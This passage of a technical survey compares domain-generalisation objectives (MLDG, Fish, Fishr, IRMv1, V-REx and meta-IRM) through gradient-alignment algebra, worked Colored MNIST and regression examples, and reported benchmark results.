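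The colour-only predictor for Colored MNIST gives a numerical check. With the size of its logits as the only parameter, the gradient of its risk is −0.05 in the first training environment and +0.05 in the second. The inner product is −0.0025, so a trial step with $\alpha = 1$ on either environment should raise the risk in the other by about 0.0025. The exact increase is 0.0027 in both cases.

The signs are opposite because the gradients add up to zero at the minimum of the pooled loss of two equally large environments. This gives $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -\|g_1\|^2$, so the agreement term is a penalty there unless both gradients are zero, in which case neither environment would change the parameters.

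### Scoring the step on the same environment

If the outer loop uses the same environment as the inner loop, the expansion becomes

$$R_i(\theta - \alpha g_i) = R_i(\theta) - \alpha \|g_i\|^2 + O(\alpha^2)$$

The squared length of a gradient is never negative, so this term can't reflect a conflict between environments. It rewards parameters where the loss in a single environment is steep, which suits MAML because its user will take another gradient step.

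The colour predictor's two risks add up to 0.845. Testing each adapted copy on the other environment raises the total to 0.851, while testing it on its own environment lowers the total to about 0.841. The direction of this effect matches Bae and colleagues' finding that their method relies on colour when the two loops may share an environment. But the effect is far too small to explain that finding by itself, because the shape predictor's total is 1.125 under either pairing, well above both colour totals.

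### Using the cosine or the gradient norm

An inner product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as on the angle between them. MLDG-GC, a variant in *Learning to Generalize*, keeps only the angle by using the cosine:

$$F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \frac{F'(\theta) \cdot G'(\theta)}{\|F'(\theta)\|\,\|G'(\theta)\|}$$

The table compares MLDG-GC and MLDG-GN with MLDG and with training on the pooled domains. MLDG-GN penalises the squared norm of the held-out gradient.

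| | Pooled baseline | MLDG | MLDG-GC | MLDG-GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, accuracy | 67.2% | 70.0% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| Pole of varying length, reward (maximum 200) | 97 | 165 | 130 | 175 |
| Pole length and cart mass vary, reward (maximum 200) | 144 | 171 | 148 | 165 |
| Car on a hill, failed trials | 5% | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Car on a hill, steps to the top when successful | 141 | 126 | 312 | – |

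MLDG-GC does worse than MLDG on every row except failed trials, and the cars it trains take more than twice as long to reach the top. Its advantage over the baseline on the first pole task is also weak evidence for the method, because training on one randomly chosen pole length scored 134. The weight on the cosine term may have been too small. MLDG used $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\beta = 1$ on PACS. If MLDG-GC used the same values, its extra term could change the objective by at most 0.0005, whereas MLDG's inner product has no upper limit.

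Later methods align gradients in other ways. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists methods that minimise the differences between gradients, reduce their variance across domains, or update a weight only when the gradient directions agree. *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (2026) applies the MLDG expansion to classes as well as domains. Its method, MEDIC, divides both the domains and the classes in two, which makes four tasks, and trains on two of them at each step. The aim is a decision boundary balanced across both classes and domains.

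### Fish: the same term without second derivatives

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, made the inner product an explicit goal. Their objective is the ERM loss minus $\gamma$ times the average inner product over all pairs of domains. Minimising it directly requires second derivatives, because the gradient of the agreement term is

$$\nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2) = H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1$$

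where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R_i$. Their algorithm, Fish, approximates this with ordinary gradient steps:

1. Copy the parameters $\theta$ to $\tilde\theta$.
2. Go through the training domains in random order. For each one, take a step of size $\alpha$ from the current $\tilde\theta$ on a batch from that domain.
3. Move the original parameters part of the way towards the result: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta)$.

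Suppose there are two domains and the first comes first. Its step is $-\alpha g_1$. The algorithm then computes the second gradient at the shifted point $\theta - \alpha g_1$, where it is approximately $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$. The total displacement is

$$\tilde\theta - \theta = -\alpha (g_1 + g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1 + O(\alpha^3)$$

In the opposite order, the second term is $\alpha^2 H_1 g_2$. The average over the two orders is

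$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde\theta - \theta] = -\alpha (g_1 + g_2) + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \nabla (g_1 \cdot g_2) + O(\alpha^3)$$

The first part of the Fish update is an ERM step, and the second increases the inner product between the two domains' gradients. Fish never computes a second derivative, but curvature enters because it evaluates each gradient after the steps on the previous domains. With more domains, the second part becomes a sum over all pairs. Each iteration needs one gradient per domain, as in ERM, but Fish has to compute them sequentially.

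Setting $\epsilon = 1$ turns Fish into plain stochastic gradient descent. It then differs from the usual ERM baseline only in that each batch comes from a single domain and each round visits every domain once. A smaller $\epsilon$ shortens the whole displacement without changing the balance between its two parts.

That balance depends on $\alpha$, so Fish doesn't allow direct control over $\gamma$. Shi and colleagues also derived a version that does, but found that changing $\gamma$ made little practical difference.

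Fish is modelled on Reptile, a fast-adaptation algorithm that *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) proposed as a simpler relative of MAML. Like Fish, Reptile takes several steps on a copy of the parameters and moves the original parameters towards the result. But all the steps in one of Reptile's inner loops use the same task, so the expansion produces inner products between gradients of batches from that task. For independent batches, the expected inner product is the squared length of the task's gradient, as in the same-environment case. Averaging over tasks in the outer loop does not create cross-environment terms, because each inner loop uses only one task.

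The table gives the objective that each algorithm decreases, to first order in $\alpha$, for two environments. The objectives are scaled so that the ordinary risk is $R_1 + R_2$.

| Algorithm | Approximate objective |
|---|---|
| Meta-IRM without its auxiliary term | $R_1 + R_2 - 2\alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$ |
| The same, ignoring second derivatives | $R_1 + R_2 - \alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$ |
| MLDG with $\beta = 1$ | $R_1 + R_2 - \alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$ |
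| Fish | $R_1 + R_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$ |
| Reptile with two inner steps | $R_1 + R_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}\alpha\,(\|g_1\|^2 + \|g_2\|^2)$ |

Nichol and colleagues found the same ordering for the within-task term: full MAML gives it the most weight, first-order MAML half as much, and Reptile the least. The weight grows with the size and number of the inner steps. But the expansion holds only while step size times the number of steps is small, so it describes meta-IRM poorly when the trial steps are large or repeated.

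### Fish and Reptile on CdSprites-N

Shi and colleagues built a data set, CdSprites-N, to test whether the choice of data for the inner loop matters. The task is to classify simple images as squares or ovals. Each of the $N$ training domains has two colours of its own, one for squares and one for ovals. In one domain, for example, every square is pink and every oval purple. Within each domain, colour and shape each predict the label perfectly. In the test set, each image gets one of the $2N$ training colours at random, so a model that has memorised the colours scores 50%.

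They varied the number of domains, $N$, from 5 to 50 and averaged results over five runs. ERM always reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy stayed close to 50% up to 20 domains and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish reached 100% test accuracy with ten domains. Minimising the explicit objective did about as well, but took roughly ten times as long. Reptile stayed at 50% for every $N$.

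Reptile's result is partly due to a failure to learn the training data. Its training accuracy fell as domains were added and levelled off at 56% above 20 domains, so for large $N$ its test score is little evidence of which feature it favours. A control experiment with Fish gives clearer evidence. When Shi and colleagues mixed its batches at random across the ten domains, test accuracy fell from 100% to 50%. The algorithm and data were the same, so the gain came from keeping the domains separate. On four collections of real images, however, separating the domains changed accuracy by only −0.1 to +2.1 percentage points.

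During training with 15 domains, the cosine between domain gradients rose under Fish but not under ERM, as the expansion predicts.

CdSprites-N suits this method unusually well because no colour appears in two training domains. Learning that pink means square does little for a domain without pink images, while learning to recognise the shapes helps in all of them. Colored MNIST is harder in this respect because the same two colours appear in both training environments and indicate the same labels.

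### Later criticisms of gradient matching

More than one update can reward agreement between gradients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* that Fish weights the gradients from all its inner steps equally, but other weightings also produce inner products between domains. These terms appear whichever weights the outer loop uses, because each gradient already reflects the effect of the earlier steps.

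The weights decrease in equal steps, so for three domains they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Apart from the size of the update, this moves the original parameters towards the average of the three intermediate copies, whereas Fish moves them towards the last copy. The argument for the change is that each inner step pulls the copy towards the best parameters for its domain and partly undoes earlier steps, so the final copy lies closest to the last domain's optimum. The average of the copies should lie closer to the centre of the domain optima. Random ordering prevents any one domain from always coming last, but a single update can still favour the domain that does.

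The decreasing weights reduce the agreement term to two-thirds of its size under equal weights, for any number of domains. With three domains and weights that sum to 1, the second gradient contains one cross-domain product and the third contains two. Equal weights give a total of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and the decreasing weights give 1/3 + 2/6 = 2/3. On PACS, the decreasing weights scored 86.5% and equal weights scored 86.1%. The gap is about the size of the variation between runs, but it is no evidence that more agreement is better. The difference was clearer with several inner steps per domain, where accuracy kept rising for the decreasing weights but eventually fell for Fish.

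Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in common implementations. Many use the Adam optimiser in the inner loop, and Adam keeps a running average of gradients, called momentum, which by default is nine-tenths the old average and one-tenth the current gradient. If three domains take turns, the current domain gets 37% of the weight and the other two get 33% and 30%, so a step meant to represent one domain is a nearly even mixture of all three. They recommend plain gradient steps in the inner loop and Adam only in the outer loop. On PACS, adding momentum to the inner loop lowered Fish's accuracy from 86.1% to 85.4%, almost the same as with randomly mixed batches (85.3%).

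Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, questioned whether Fish produces steady agreement. In each round, they computed the Fish update and the update from training on each domain alone, all from the same starting parameters, and measured the angle between the Fish update and each single-domain update. On Colored MNIST and PACS, these angles fluctuated considerably, and the angles to different domains moved together less than under ERM. Do and colleagues attribute this to Fish's sequential steps, which pull the copy of the model towards one domain after another.

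This does not directly contradict Shi and colleagues' measurements on CdSprites-N, because they compared the domain gradients with each other, whereas Do and colleagues compared each domain's update with the combined one. Domain gradients can agree on average while the combined update still fluctuates from round to round.

Their alternative, POGM, trains a separate copy of the model on each domain, so the order of the domains no longer matters. It averages the copies' displacements, then adds a weighted combination of them that agrees poorly with the average, to protect the worst-served domain. The added term's length is a fixed fraction of the average's, half in their main setting, which keeps the update close to that of ERM.

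A further objection concerns how much agreement can achieve even if an algorithm attains it. Ballas and Diou (2026), in *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary*, describe alignment as a necessary condition for invariance under certain assumptions, but show that it does not guarantee low risk. For a model with a single parameter, their formula for the expected excess risk (the risk above that of the best parameter value) is approximately

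$$\frac{v}{2Kh} + \frac{\tau^2 h}{2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of training environments, $v$ is the variance of their gradients at the best parameter value, $h$ is the average curvature of the loss, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise in the trained parameter. Aligned gradients make $v$ small, which reduces only the first term. If the loss curves sharply, a little noise still makes the second term large. Ballas and Diou prove that neither term limits the other, using quadratic losses whose curvature and gradient variance can be set independently.

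The formula assumes that the training environments are random draws from the same population as the environments where the predictor will later be used. The reversed test set of Colored MNIST breaks this assumption, since nothing like it occurs in training.

### A change of sign and a change of strength

In an appendix, Do and colleagues warn that gradient matching struggles when the training domains resemble each other and the test domain differs from them. Colored MNIST illustrates why. Suppose a model's only parameter is the size of the logit it attaches to a feature. When that parameter is zero, the gradient is $0.5 - q$, where $q$ is the probability that the feature matches the label.

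| Feature | $p_e = 0.1$ | $p_e = 0.2$ | $p_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.40 |
| Shape | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

In the two training environments, the product of the colour gradients is 0.12 and that of the shape gradients is 0.0625. Both are positive, so agreement between the training environments gives no reason to reject colour, which has the larger product. If the reversed environment were also available for training, its colour gradient would have the opposite sign to the other two, giving products of −0.16 and −0.12, while the shape gradients would still agree across all three environments. Adding this environment would also reduce ERM's reliance on colour, because opposed gradients partly cancel in the pooled data.

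As the model relies more on colour, the gradient becomes $s - q$, where $s$ is the probability the model gives to the label that the colour indicates, and $q$ is how often colour matches the label in that environment. The product of the two training environments' gradients, $(s - 0.9)(s - 0.8)$, is negative only when $s$ lies between 0.8 and 0.9. Both environments therefore train the model to use colour, and differ only in whether they push its confidence towards 80% or 90%. For the gradients to conflict from the start, when $s = 0.5$, colour must match the label more than half the time in one training environment and less than half the time in the other.

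## How the objective differs from an IRM-style penalty

On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and V-REx both penalise the use of colour, while agreement between the training gradients gives no reason to reject it. The methods disagree because IRMv1 uses the derivative of each risk with respect to a single number, V-REx uses the risks themselves, and a small trial step introduces the inner product of the full gradients. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2021) bases its penalty on the variance of the gradients of individual examples.

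For two environments, the table gives the term that each method adds to the sum of the risks, or to their average for Fishr. Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two risks, $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the meta-losses, and $v_e$ lists the gradient variance of every weight in environment $e$.

| Method | Extra term | The term is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | $\lambda \sum_e (dR_e/dw)^2$ | no small rescaling of the output would lower either risk |
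| V-REx | $\tfrac14 \beta\,(R_1 - R_2)^2$ | the two risks are equal |
| Fishr | $\tfrac14 \lambda\,\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert^2$ | each weight has the same gradient variance in both environments |
| Meta-IRM, from a small trial step | $-2\alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$ | the gradients are at right angles, or one of them is zero |
| Meta-IRM, auxiliary term | $\tfrac12 \lambda\,\lvert L_1 - L_2\rvert$ | the two meta-losses are equal |

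The inner-product term is the only one that can be negative. The others have a minimum of zero, so a large enough weight forces the model towards the points where they vanish. The inner product has no such target, because it keeps rewarding longer and better aligned gradients whatever its current value.

### Which part of the gradient counts

For a linear predictor with weights $\theta$, multiplying the output by $w$ is the same as multiplying $\theta$ by $w$. The chain rule then turns IRMv1's penalty for one environment into

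$$\big(\theta \cdot \nabla R_e(\theta)\big)^2$$

The IRM-style penalty depends only on the component of the gradient along $\theta$, so even a large gradient adds nothing to the penalty if it is perpendicular to $\theta$.

For linear models with convex risks, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that $\theta \cdot \nabla R_e(\theta)$ is zero in every environment exactly when $\theta$ can be split into a linear representation and a linear head that is optimal in every environment. Under squared loss, the condition for each environment describes an ellipsoid in weight space, and the invariant predictors lie where the ellipsoids meet. They always meet at $\theta = 0$, the predictor that ignores its input, so IRMv1 relies on the ordinary risk to rule it out.

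IRMv1 in effect tests whether the model's current output has the right scale in each environment. The inner product $g_1 \cdot g_2$ uses every direction, including those that would add features the model does not yet use, so it also depends on what the model could gain from them. Adding a spurious feature can produce a gain in every training environment.

### Fishr: matching the variance of gradients

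Fish and the other gradient-matching methods start by averaging the gradients within an environment, which hides how much individual examples disagree. Fishr keeps this information. For each weight in the model, it computes the variance of the gradient across the examples of environment $e$ and collects the results in the vector $v_e$. With $m$ environments and $\bar v$ for the mean of these vectors, the penalty is

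$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{e} \lVert v_e - \bar v \rVert^2$$

In the last layer of a classifier, Fishr is closely related to V-REx. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the layer's bias (its constant term) is the predicted probability minus the label. The mean square of this difference is the mean squared error, so matching it across environments amounts to V-REx with squared error in place of log loss. For each of the other weights, the gradient is the same difference multiplied by the weight's input feature. If the features are binary, Fishr therefore matches the risks within each group of examples that share a feature, which is a stricter condition than V-REx.

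The colour-only predictor for Colored MNIST, which gives probability 0.85 to the label that colour indicates, shows the effect on the bias. Its mean squared error is 0.0925 where colour matches the label 90% of the time and 0.1625 where it matches 80% of the time. The bias alone therefore contributes $0.035^2 = 0.0012$ to the penalty. The shape-only predictor has an error of 0.1875 in both environments and contributes nothing.

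Networks trained on Colored MNIST behaved the same way. Compared with ERM, Fishr cut the squared difference between the two training risks from 0.01 to 0.0000038, although its penalty doesn't include the risks. It also cut the squared distance between the second derivatives of the two losses from 0.29 to 0.00027. Ramé and colleagues had aimed for this second effect, because the variance of a weight's gradient approximates the curvature of the loss in that weight. If the curvatures differ, a small change in the weights can leave the loss almost unchanged in one environment and raise it sharply in another. They acknowledge that the approximation lacks a full theoretical justification, since it is valid only when the model's predictions are close to the labels.

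Fish and Fishr are complementary. Fish matches the average gradients of the environments, and Fishr matches the variance of the gradients around those averages. Ramé and colleagues got their best results by matching both.

### A regression with one spurious feature

Arjovsky and colleagues introduce IRM with a small regression problem in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, e^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, e^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

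The noise variance $e^2$ changes between environments. They use 10 and 20, but 1 and 4 make the arithmetic easier. A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the squared-error risk

$$R_e(a, b) = e^2 \big[ (1 - a - b)^2 + (1 - b)^2 \big] + b^2$$

The invariant predictor is $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, which uses only the cause of $Y$. The best predictor for the first environment alone is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and for the second it is $(0.2, 0.8)$. ERM on the pooled data gives a predictor between these two, $(2/7, 5/7) \approx (0.286, 0.714)$. The table also includes a third candidate, $(0, 1)$, which uses only the effect of $Y$.

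| | Invariant (1, 0) | Pooled ERM (0.286, 0.714) | Effect only (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 1 and 4 | 0.592 and 0.837 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient, $e^2 = 1$ | (0, −2) | (0, 0.857) | (0, 2) |
| Gradient, $e^2 = 4$ | (0, −8) | (0, −0.857) | (0, 2) |
| IRMv1 penalty, summed | 0 | 0.75 | 8 |
| V-REx variance | 2.25 | 0.015 | 0 |
| Fishr penalty | 10,116 | 163 | 180 |
| Inner product of gradients | 16 | −0.73 | 4 |

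Only IRMv1 selects the invariant predictor, $(1, 0)$. Its penalty there is zero because both gradients lie along the $X_2$ axis, at right angles to the weights. At the pooled solution, $\theta \cdot \nabla R_e$ is 0.714 × 0.857 = 0.612 in one environment and −0.612 in the other, so the penalty, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.75. The penalty is zero only at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. Their total risks are 5 and 10, so minimising the risk selects $(1, 0)$.

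The choice matters as soon as $X_2$ becomes less reliable. If the variance of its own noise rises from 1 to 100 while $e^2$ stays at 1, the invariant predictor's risk is still 1, but the pooled solution's is 51. This is not visible in the training data, where the invariant predictor has three and a half times the total risk of the pooled one. Lopez-Paz makes the general point that a model of the true process can have a higher training error than one that relies on spurious correlations.

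V-REx prefers the effect-only predictor, which is the worst of the three if $X_2$ changes. When the cause is used to predict $Y$, the variance of the error is that of the noise in $Y$, which differs between environments. When $X_2$ itself is used as the prediction, the error has variance 1 in both. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives this failure for the same model, showing that requiring equal risks selects the effect-based predictor when the noise in $Y$ varies and the cause-based one when only the noise in $X_2$ varies. Experiments with ten-dimensional versions of the two features confirmed this. In one setting with varying noise in $Y$, the mean squared error in the weights on the non-causal features was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for V-REx. Correcting each risk for the variance of $Y$ did not solve the problem, and it made V-REx worse in the settings where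 it had worked.

Fishr has the same problem more severely because its gradients grow with both the size of the inputs and the error. Its penalty at $(1, 0)$ is about 60 times its penalty at the pooled solution. Ramé and colleagues designed Fishr for classification, where the predictions and labels are bounded, so this example is weak evidence of how it behaves in its usual applications.

The inner product at $(1, 0)$ is large and positive. A step that raises $b$ from zero lowers the risk in both environments, so the gradients give no sign that $X_2$ is unreliable. The inner-product term lowers the objective at this point because the gradients are large, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ it slightly weakens the pull towards $X_2$, from 10 to 8.4. Training still moves on to a predictor that uses $X_2$.

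### Where a small trial step moves the solution

At the pooled solution, the two gradients are opposite, so the inner-product term is a penalty there. The question is in which direction the solution moves to reduce it. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the matrices of second derivatives, the first-order shift $\delta$ solves

$$(H_1 + H_2)\,\delta = 2\alpha\,(H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1)$$

For this regression the matrices are

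$$H_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8 \\ 8 & 18 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $g_1 = (0, 0.857)$ and $g_2 = (0, -0.857)$, the right-hand side is $2\alpha\,(5.14, 10.29)$, and the solution is

$$\delta = 2\alpha\,(0.147,\ 0.367)$$

So the trial step makes the predictor rely more on $X_2$, the spurious feature. The first-order approximation is good for small steps. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it predicts $(0.289, 0.722)$, and minimising the two meta-losses exactly gives $(0.289, 0.723)$. The effect is stronger at $\alpha = 0.05$, where the exact solution is $(0.321, 0.830)$, well beyond the first-order prediction. Above about $\alpha = 0.09$, repeated gradient steps on the second environment would diverge.

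The reason for the direction is visible along the line $a + b = 1$, which contains the pooled solution and the best predictors for both environments. The gradients conflict only when $b$ is between 0.5 and 0.8, the best values for the two environments. Above 0.8, both risks fall if $b$ decreases, so the gradients agree. The conflict is worst halfway, at 0.65. The pooled value, 0.714, is above that, so the quickest way out of the conflict is to increase $b$.

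The direction of the shift therefore depends on the details of the data. If the first environment supplied more than about 71% of the examples, the pooled value would be below 0.65 and the same term would push it down. The term would also push the value down if $e^2$ stayed at 1 and the variance of the noise in $X_2$ were 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The pooled solution is then $(0.714, 0.286)$, and the shift is $2\alpha\,(0.367, -0.367)$, away from $X_2$. Yet at $(1, 0)$ the gradients are $(0, -2)$ in both environments, so both favour using $X_2$. In each case the small step moves the solution towards the nearer of the two environments' own optima, neither of which is the invariant predictor.

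The result differs for a feature whose correlation with $Y$ changes sign between environments. Suppose $X_2$ equals $-Y$ plus noise in the second environment, with $e^2$ again 1 and 4. The gradients at $(1, 0)$ become $(0, -2)$ and $(0, 8)$. Their inner product is −16, so a small step that puts weight on $X_2$ in one environment raises the risk in the other. However, the inner-product term does not remove $X_2$ from the pooled solution, $(0.824, -0.294)$. It shifts that solution by $2\alpha\,(3.00, -0.92)$, which makes the coefficient of $X_2$ more negative.

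These results count against the general claim in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) that matching gradients across domains encourages a model to use the relationships that causation keeps fixed. In the regression, rewarding the inner product of the gradients need not encourage this. IGA, another version of gradient matching, minimises the squared distance between the two gradients. Its penalty is 36 at $(1, 0)$ and zero at $(0, 1)$, so it favours the effect over the cause, as V-REx does.

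The calculation covers a linear model under squared loss, and gradient matching does work on other linear problems. Ramé and colleagues tried logistic regression on the Fish paper's artificial data set, which has one invariant feature and three whose link to the label varies between domains.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weight on invariant feature | Weights on spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
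| ERM | 97% | 57% | 2.8 | 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 |
| Fish | 93% | 93% | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 |
| Fishr | 93% | 93% | 2.0 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.0 |

Both methods left some weight on the spurious features, but reduced it enough for the invariant feature to determine the prediction. That is sufficient for accurate classification, but the remaining weight would still add error in a regression.

Shi and colleagues also checked whether Fish increases agreement on real-world data by tracking the cosine between domain gradients on five data sets from WILDS, a collection of problems with shifts between sources. At the end of training, the cosine after an update was higher under Fish than under ERM on all five. But the regression shows that more agreement and less reliance on spurious features are separate outcomes.

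### The spread of meta-losses and the variance of risks

Meta-IRM's auxiliary term looks much like V-REx. Bae and colleagues point out that their term acts on the losses of the adapted models, not on the risks of the model itself as in V-REx. They also normally give it a very small weight, whereas V-REx relies on a large one.

With two environments and a small trial step, the distinction between adapted and unadapted models disappears. The meta-losses are approximately

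$$L_1 = R_2 - \alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2, \qquad L_2 = R_1 - \alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

With two environments, both meta-losses contain the same inner product, so it cancels in their difference. Their standard deviation is therefore $\sigma = \tfrac12 |R_1 - R_2|$, the square root of V-REx's variance. The colour-only predictor for Colored MNIST is consistent with this, as its meta-losses have a standard deviation of 0.087 and its risks have a variance of 0.0075. A difference between the two penalties proportional to $\alpha$ appears only with three or more environments, where different pairs have different inner products. With two, the penalties differ only under larger or repeated steps.

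The auxiliary term therefore inherits V-REx's weakness when one environment is noisier. In the regression with $e^2 = 1$ and 4, and with a trial step close to zero, the coefficient of $X_2$ that minimises meta-IRM's full objective is

$$b = \frac{5 + 1.5\lambda}{7 + 1.5\lambda}$$

It rises from 0.714 without the term to 0.8 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.91 at $\lambda = 10$. With V-REx, it also rises, reaching 0.93 at $\beta = 1000$.

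The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ differ partly because they multiply quantities in different units. V-REx penalises $\sigma^2$, so the gradient of its penalty shrinks as the risks approach each other. Meta-IRM penalises $\sigma$, and with two environments it multiplies their gradients by $1 + \lambda/2$ and $1 - \lambda/2$ however small the gap between the risks is. At $\sigma = 0.001$, V-REx needs $\beta = 10{,}000$ to match the penalty gradient that Meta-IRM has with $\lambda = 20$.

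On Colored MNIST, $\lambda$ had to exceed about 3.2 for the shape-only predictor to beat the colour-only one after a single small step. Below that, the term weighted by $\lambda$ can stabilise training but cannot by itself explain why the learned predictor rejects colour. Bae and colleagues' ablation is consistent with this. Removing the term lowered test accuracy only from 70.4% to 64.2%, but it raised the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 to 3.2 points.

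### Choosing the weight and the moment

Penalty weights have no common scale, so a weight that works for one method is no guide to the weight another needs. For the same two Colored MNIST predictors, the shape predictor has the lower objective value once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19 in IRMv1 and once $\beta$ exceeds about 37 in V-REx. For Fishr, counting only the bias, the threshold is about 114.

Nor does passing such a threshold finish the job. In the regression, IRMv1's objective is lower at $(1, 0)$ than at the pooled solution once $\lambda$ exceeds 4.8, but the minimum itself approaches $(1, 0)$ slowly. The two ellipses on which $\theta \cdot \nabla R_e$ is zero touch at that point without crossing, so the summed penalty grows only as $2.1\,b^4$ if $a$ adjusts to $b$. The total risk meanwhile falls by about $10b$. Balancing the two gives

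$$b \approx \left( \frac{1.18}{\lambda} \right)^{1/3}$$

The coefficient of $X_2$ is still about 0.1 at $\lambda = 1000$ and 0.01 at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$. Each tenfold reduction requires a thousandfold increase in $\lambda$.

Practitioners use very large penalty weights. Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings for Colored MNIST from 50 random trials, and the $\lambda$ they selected was about 91,000. They applied it only from epoch 190 of 501, after training with a low weight. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) slightly modifies V-REx's penalty and uses theory to derive a scheme for tuning its weight, but such schemes do not determine when to apply the penalty.

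The timing of the jump in penalty weight has a large effect. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that, on Colored MNIST, both IRMv1 and V-REx work best if the weight jumps after about 100 epochs. If it jumps too early, the network has not yet learned useful features, and the penalty drives it towards a constant prediction. If it jumps too late, the network has begun to memorise the training images, so the losses and gradients are close to zero in both environments and the penalties have little effect on training. With enough training, ERM alone makes both penalties small. The paper suggests raising the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy starts to grow, a rule based on observations of these same runs.

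Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved a bound that explains the late failure. If the training risks add up to at most $\delta$, then in every training environment

$$\left( \frac{dR_e}{dw} \right)^2 \le 2L\delta$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative can change with $w$. A network that reaches a low training loss through spurious features thus gets a small penalty automatically. V-REx has the same problem, since the variance of non-negative risks that add up to $\delta$ is at most $\delta^2/4$. So does the inner product, because both gradients shrink with the loss. Large networks that can memorise their training data are therefore a hard case for all of these objectives.

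The proposed remedy squares the derivative for each example before averaging, then penalises differences in this average between environments. The averaged square is never smaller than IRMv1's penalty, but label noise keeps it above zero even for a perfect invariant predictor. In the regression, it adds up to 68 at $(1, 0)$ and 28 at the pooled solution, so the invariant predictor loses the advantage it had under IRMv1.

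Training with a small trial step is less likely to get stuck at constant predictions. At $(0, 0)$ in the regression, IRMv1's penalty is zero, while the gradients are $(-2, -4)$ and $(-8, -16)$ and the total risk falls steeply. Meta-IRM can therefore use the same objective from the start, without a jump in the penalty weight. However, the user has to choose the size and number of trial steps, the weight of the auxiliary term, the rate of gradient dropout and the threshold for stopping. MLDG needs only the step size $\alpha$ and the weight $\beta$ beyond the usual training settings. Fishr adds three settings: the penalty weight, when the penalty takes effect, and a smoothing rate for the variances, which are unreliable when estimated from small batches.

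Poor settings can hide a method's strengths. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested 340 random combinations of settings on versions of Colored MNIST whose training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. For some strong differences between environments, IRMv1 never beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 2.0% to 23.7% of the trials.

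Ordinary training choices such as batch size can matter as much as the penalty. Zhang and colleagues compared seven IRM-style methods on Colored MNIST, averaging accuracy over test sets in which the correlation between colour and label varied in strength. When each update used all 50,000 training images, as in the original IRM code, the averages ranged from 65.4% to 67.9%. With small batches, they ranged from 67.7% to 68.8%. Every method improved, and the gap between the best and worst shrank by more than half. Researchers who compare methods at only one batch size can therefore mistake a difference in optimisation for a difference between objectives.

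### Cost

V-REx adds almost no computation to ERM, because its gradient is a weighted sum of the environment gradients that ERM already computes. The weight for environment $e$ is $1 + 2\beta(R_e - \bar R)/m$, where $\bar R$ is the mean risk. IRMv1 also adds little computation, because the derivative with respect to $w$ depends only on the model's outputs and the labels.

Applying Fishr to the whole network would take a lot of memory, since it would have to store a separate gradient for every example. On real images, Ramé and colleagues apply it only to the last layer. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, this added 2.7% to the training time on PACS and 6.5% on DomainNet, where the last layer is about 50 times larger than on PACS.

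The meta-learning methods take longer to train because each trial step must finish before the next gradient can be computed. With five environments and one trial step per copy, meta-IRM computes 25 gradients and five second-derivative products per iteration, while V-REx computes five gradients. According to Ramé and colleagues, the training time of Fish, which also works sequentially, is ERM's multiplied by the number of environments.

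## Does meta-IRM solve the original IRM problem?

Bae and colleagues claim that meta-IRM solves the IRM problem itself, which IRMv1 only approximates. If so, meta-IRM's extra computation would be easier to justify. IRM and MAML are both bi-level, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. Bae and colleagues propose that MAML's inner loop, which fits the model to each environment, corresponds to IRM's constraint, while the outer loop learns the representation. On the project page, they write more cautiously that MAML's structure "maps onto" the IRM objective, but also that they "directly solve" the ideal problem.

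### Which layers adapt

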